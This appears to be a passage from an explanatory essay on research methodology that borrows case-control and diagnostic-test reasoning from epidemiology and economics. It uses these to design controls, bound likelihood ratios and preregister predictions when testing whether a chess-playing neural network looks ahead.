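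Contamination and mismatch fit into one formula. Let f_T be the false positive rate for networks like the target and f_C the rate for uncontaminated controls. For a target with the mechanism,

s − r = (s − f_T) + (f_T − f_C) − c(s − f_C)

The term s − f_T is the difference the mechanism makes, f_T − f_C is the error from a poor match, and c(s − f_C) is the loss from contamination. If f_T equals f_C, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

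Assurance of absence is now a number, 1 − c. A control matches the target well enough for a particular test if f_C is close to f_T, even if the two networks differ in ways that don't affect the test. Three controls for the same test might look like this, where the correct likelihood ratio is 1.5:

| Control | c | f_C | Controls that test positive | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
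| Random copy | 0 | 0.10 | 10% | 9 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.90 | 0.60 | 87% | 1.03 |
| Network trained to use stored patterns | 0.05 | 0.55 | 57% | 1.6 |

The network with stored patterns comes closest because it meets both standards reasonably well. A bad control can also produce the right answer by accident. If c were 0.625 and f_C were 0.1, the two errors would cancel and r would be exactly 0.6.

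To guard against mismatch between cases and controls, epidemiologists have a rule to make all comparisons within one study base, roughly the population that the cases came from (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992, *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*). A trained network and a random one come from different populations in this sense.

When no single control is good enough, *Phantom Evidence* suggests using several imperfect ones to bound the false positive rate. Random copies give a lower bound on f_T if training tends to raise the false positive rate. Late checkpoints give an upper bound if they match the target closely, since contamination can only raise their positive rate. In the table, these bounds are 0.10 and 0.87, so the likelihood ratio is between 1.03 and 9. If only 20 percent of the late checkpoints had tested positive, the ratio would be between 4.5 and 9, which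 is useful evidence at either end. A negative result on a closely matched control is therefore valuable even if nobody was sure beforehand that the control lacked the mechanism.

### Contaminated controls in economics

Economists have studied the contamination problem in surveys. A case-control study compares cases, people who have some outcome, with controls, people who don't. In *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls*, Imbens and Lancaster (1993; journal version, Lancaster and Imbens 1996) study what happens when the controls are instead a sample of the whole population, with outcomes unrecorded. For example, a researcher might compare unemployed people with respondents to a general survey that didn't ask about employment.

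Let g(x) be the share of the population with attributes x, P(x) the probability that such a person is a case, and q the overall share of cases. The share of people with attributes x is P(x)g(x)/q among the cases and g(x) in the survey. Dividing the first share by the second gives P(x)/q, which is how many times as likely a person with those attributes is to be a case as the average person. To find P(x), the researcher has to know q or assume a particular formula for P(x).

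The same reasoning applies to networks. The cases could be networks with planted look-ahead, and the mixed group could be ordinary chess networks. If 60 percent of the planted networks and 20 percent of the ordinary ones get a high test score, a high-scoring ordinary network is three times as likely to look ahead as the average ordinary network. The probability that it looks ahead is 30 percent if 10 percent of ordinary networks do, and 90 percent if 30 percent do. The share of ordinary networks that look ahead can't be more than a third, because the probability for high scorers would then exceed 1.

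So a researcher can rank the ordinary networks by how likely they are to have the mechanism without knowing how many of them have it. The ranking depends on the planted networks being typical of all networks with the mechanism, which is doubtful because planted networks are usually small and trained in unusual ways.

Imbens and Lancaster also warn against ignoring the contamination. Logistic regression correctly estimates how each attribute affects the odds in an ordinary case-control study, but not when the controls are contaminated, because the sampled data then no longer follow a logistic curve.

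In their simulations, the method worked better when the contamination rate, q, was known. They simulated 200 studies, each with 400 observations, under each of three sets of assumptions. The method always converged when q was known, but without q it failed to converge in 11, 2 and 19 of the 200 runs. In the first set, knowing q also reduced the spread of the estimated baseline from 0.98 to 0.10. A researcher with contaminated controls may therefore gain more from finding out what fraction are contaminated than from adding more controls.

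### Two tests and no certain cases

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a test without knowing for certain who has the disease. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that they can do this by giving two tests to everyone in two populations.

Each population produces four counts: people positive on both tests, on only the old test, on only the new test, and on neither. Once the total is fixed, three of these can vary, so two populations provide six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and false positive rate of each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. Hui and Walter derived formulas for all six, under these assumptions:

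- The disease is more common in one population than in the other.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- Among people with the same true status, an error on one test doesn't make an error on the other more likely.
- The tests are better than guessing. Without this assumption there is a second solution, in which the healthy people are the sick ones.

They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district study and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. The sanatorium study had reported that the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture. These figures are close to the estimates, but they come from the same study as the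 second group, so the agreement is not an independent check.

It also covers only missed cases. Both tests check for a skin reaction on the arm, so anything else that makes the skin react could cause a false positive on both. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

Later researchers have taken more care over this assumption. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* (2022) evaluates four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of them measure the same biological process, so the analysis allows their errors to be correlated. This adds unknowns, and estimating them requires more data or prior information.

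For chess networks, the two tests could be a probe for the third move and patching of the third-move square, and the populations could be large and small networks. The calculation could easily mistake another property for look-ahead. Suppose that no network in either population looks ahead, but 70 percent of the large ones and 20 percent of the small ones store tactical patterns. Each test is positive on 90 percent of networks with stored patterns and 10 percent of the rest. Hui and Walter's formulas would fit these results perfectly and give estimates that 70 percent of the large networks and 20 percent of the small ones have "the mechanism". The data can't identify that mechanism as look-ahead, because the method finds whatever property makes the two tests agree.

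The assumption of equal error rates fails if the tests give false positives on 60 percent of trained networks and 10 percent of random ones. Random networks would then be a poor second population, despite the advantage that almost none of them look ahead.

The method can also require a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* (2018), which plans a trial of a test for tuberculosis in cattle, estimates that 50,000 samples would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 70 percent to within about five percentage points. The number depends on how common the condition is in each population, but few researchers could train even a thousand chess networks. Measuring s and f on networks with planted mechanisms is more practical, if the rates also apply to the networks being studied.

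### When several controls add up

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the results are independent both among networks that have the mechanism and among networks that lack it. Suppose a network that looks ahead always passes three comparisons, and a network without look-ahead passes each one with probability 0.2. If the false passes are independent, a network without look-ahead passes all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and the likelihood ratio is 125. But if the same 20 percent of these networks pass every comparison, such as those with stored patterns, the probability stays at 0.2 and the ratio is only 5, the same as after one comparison.

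Repeating the same comparison has a similar limit. *Phantom Evidence* gives a formula for how many independent results n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With ρ = 0.1, 100 results are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of results is worth more than ten.

Evidence from several controls accumulates when they test for different rival explanations. Suppose that if a chess network doesn't look ahead, its positive results have one of four causes: structure that random networks also have (probability 0.2), the importance of any square where pieces are fighting (0.2), general chess knowledge (0.2), or stored patterns (0.4). Suppose also that each control detects the explanation it tests for nine times out of ten and never detects another, and that a network that looks ahead passes every control.

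| Controls passed | Chance that a network without look-ahead passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random copies | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus other contested squares | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus networks with general chess knowledge | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| The same, plus networks with stored patterns | 0.10 | 10 |

Without the last control, a researcher could repeat the other three forever and never get a likelihood ratio above 1/0.4 = 2.5, because stored patterns would pass every time. Multiplying the controls' separate likelihood ratios is wrong here too, but this time it understates the evidence. The separate ratios are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6, and their product is only 2.8. The combined ratio is 10 because each control rules out an explanation that the others don't.

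Researchers may disagree about how probable each rival explanation is, since this is a matter of judgement. Writing the probabilities down still helps, because it shows which control is worth building next. For example, another hundred random copies will hardly persuade a critic who thinks stored patterns are the most likely explanation.

### A set of controls for the chess claim

The claim needs exact wording before anyone can choose controls for it. Here, the claim is that on puzzles a weaker network fails, the target network chooses its first move partly by working out what it can play after the opponent's reply. Recognising a stored pattern does not count as working this out. The puzzles should include a fixed share of each type, since Cruz found that the effects vary greatly between types.

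Jenner and colleagues have already run some of these comparisons on Leela, so the table plans them for a new network. The planted networks play a chess endgame small enough for a lookup table to list the best moves. A patching result counts as positive if it exceeds a threshold the researcher sets using separate planted networks. All thresholds are illustrative.

| Control | Rival explanation it addresses | Predicted result | Result that would refute or weaken the claim |
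|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with planted look-ahead (positive control) | None; it checks that the test can find look-ahead | Patching the third-move square is positive on at least 80% | Positive on under 50%: patching is too insensitive to help decide the claim |
| 100 random copies, with a new probe for each | The probe works out the third move from the board by itself | The target's probe beats every copy by at least 20 percentage points | Any copy comes within 20 points: the probe gives no support to the claim that training made the move readable |
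| Other contested squares in the target, with edits of equal size | Any square where pieces are fighting matters | Patching the third-move square has at least twice the effect | A smaller ratio: the effect isn't specific to the third move |
| Directions fitted after shuffling third-move squares among puzzles with the same first move | The fitted direction reflects the first move or the type of puzzle | The shuffled version has less than half the effect | Half or more: use of the third move is not established |
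| Networks of the same design trained only to list attacked squares | General knowledge of the board is enough | Their probes score at least 20 points below the target's | They score as well: the probe reflects general knowledge |
| Checkpoints and separately trained weaker networks | Everything improves with training | The patching effect follows success on these puzzles more closely than success at recognising drawn endgames | It follows both equally closely: it may reflect general improvement |
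| Networks with planted stored patterns that play the same moves as those with planted look-ahead | Stored patterns produce the same patching results | Patching is positive on at most 10% | Positive about as often as with planted look-ahead: patching can't favour look-ahead over patterns |
| Pairs of networks trained like the target, one without any examples of a certain family of mates | The network has memorised the patterns it needs | The network without the examples solves at least 80% as many of these mates as its twin | It solves few of them, even for narrow families: strong evidence against general look-ahead |

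The researcher should run the positive control first, because the other patching results mean little if patching can't find look-ahead where it is known to exist.

Counting how many controls the target passes would be misleading. A network with stored patterns could easily pass the comparisons with random copies, contested squares, shuffled squares and attacked squares, since it also uses information about the third move. If the target passes those four but patching is positive on 60 percent of the networks with planted patterns, the researcher can claim that the target uses information about the third-move square. The claim that it works out the moves would then depend on the results from the networks trained without certain mates.

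That last comparison tests new networks trained in the same way as the target, but the target itself may have learned something different. The comparison is most convincing if several pairs with different random seeds agree and if patching gives similar results on the new networks and on the target.

A positive result on a weaker network does not count against the claim by itself, because the network may look ahead. Suppose the planted networks give a detection rate of s = 0.9 and a false positive rate of f = 0.1, and the researcher thought beforehand that the weaker network had an even chance of looking ahead. After a positive result, the probability that it does is cs/r = 0.45/0.5, or 90 percent, so the network is much more likely to look ahead than the result is to be a false positive. If f were 0.6, the same result would raise the probability only to 60 percent.

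### Fixing the predictions beforehand

The thresholds in the table are useful only if the researcher can't change them later. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 0.1, and a researcher tries seven independent versions of it and reports the best. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52. Since a network with the mechanism would almost certainly pass at least one version, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.9. This drop is nearly as large as the one from contaminating half the controls, but here the evidence is actually weaker, not just underestimated. *Phantom Evidence* therefore recommends running each control through the whole analysis, including any choice of the best version.

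Interpretability researchers have begun to register their predictions. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets, one for developing each method, one for choosing the layer and other settings, and one for the final test. Eftekharizadeh analysed the final set once and ruled out replacing a method that failed on it, because replacing each failed method amounts to searching for one that passes.

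*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model, tests each prediction by comparing a confidence interval with a threshold set in advance. For the chess probe, an interval from 25 to 35 points would be entirely above the 20-point threshold, while one from 15 to 35 would leave the question open. The design changed once, to correct an error, and the public record shows that the change preceded the experimental data.

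A register also needs a place for tests that didn't work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if a check on the measurement or intervention failed, and it never becomes a pass or a failure later. In the chess plan, the patching predictions would become unscoreable if patching missed most of the planted look-ahead. *Natural Ungrokking* also reserves three random seeds for replication, and nobody has evaluated the networks trained with them.

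Fixed thresholds can make failures more informative. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits these thresholds with three of its most useful results, including the finding that a common shortcut for estimating patching effects ranked the effects in roughly the wrong order near the end of training. The paper sets no threshold for probe accuracy, because a complex enough probe could reach it. The chess plan avoids this problem by setting a threshold for the difference between the target and its random copies.

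Registration prevents a researcher from choosing the most favourable analysis, but another reasonable analysis might still give a different answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers make when they look for circuits, using only options from published work. It then translates each circuit into the kind of statement that European law requires about high-risk AI systems. The statements are unstable, even when any one of the choices is held fixed. A chess researcher could register a few alternative analyses, such as two ways of corrupting the board, and predict that the conclusion will hold for all of them.

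*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions, and audits ten papers. For a set of controls, these assumptions include the researcher's estimate of c for each control and the reasons for thinking its false positive rate is close to the target's.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines, including one to run each method on null baselines such as random models and scrambled labels. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare.

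Lan and colleagues also propose software that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone disproved an assumption, the software would flag every claim that relies on it. This would be particularly useful for controls that turn out to contain the mechanism. Suppose ten papers use the same small chess network as a negative control, and a later study finds that it looks ahead. Readers of all ten would need to know, because some of the papers may have rejected a good test when it came out positive on that network. The software doesn't exist yet. Lan and colleagues also caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

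A researcher who studies a well-known network can't fully avoid hindsight, because earlier papers have already reported which squares and attention heads matter. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes avoiding hindsight in experiments that use language models by registering the analysis, and a rule for choosing the confirmatory model, before that model exists. The approach relies on the observation that settings chosen to get a desired result from one model often fail to produce it with another.

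The chess claim suits this approach because the Leela project keeps releasing stronger networks. A researcher could register the whole table for the first official transformer released after a certain date. The new network may have no counterpart at the twelfth head in layer 12, so the researcher would have to register a procedure for finding such a head on one set of puzzles and testing its effect on another.
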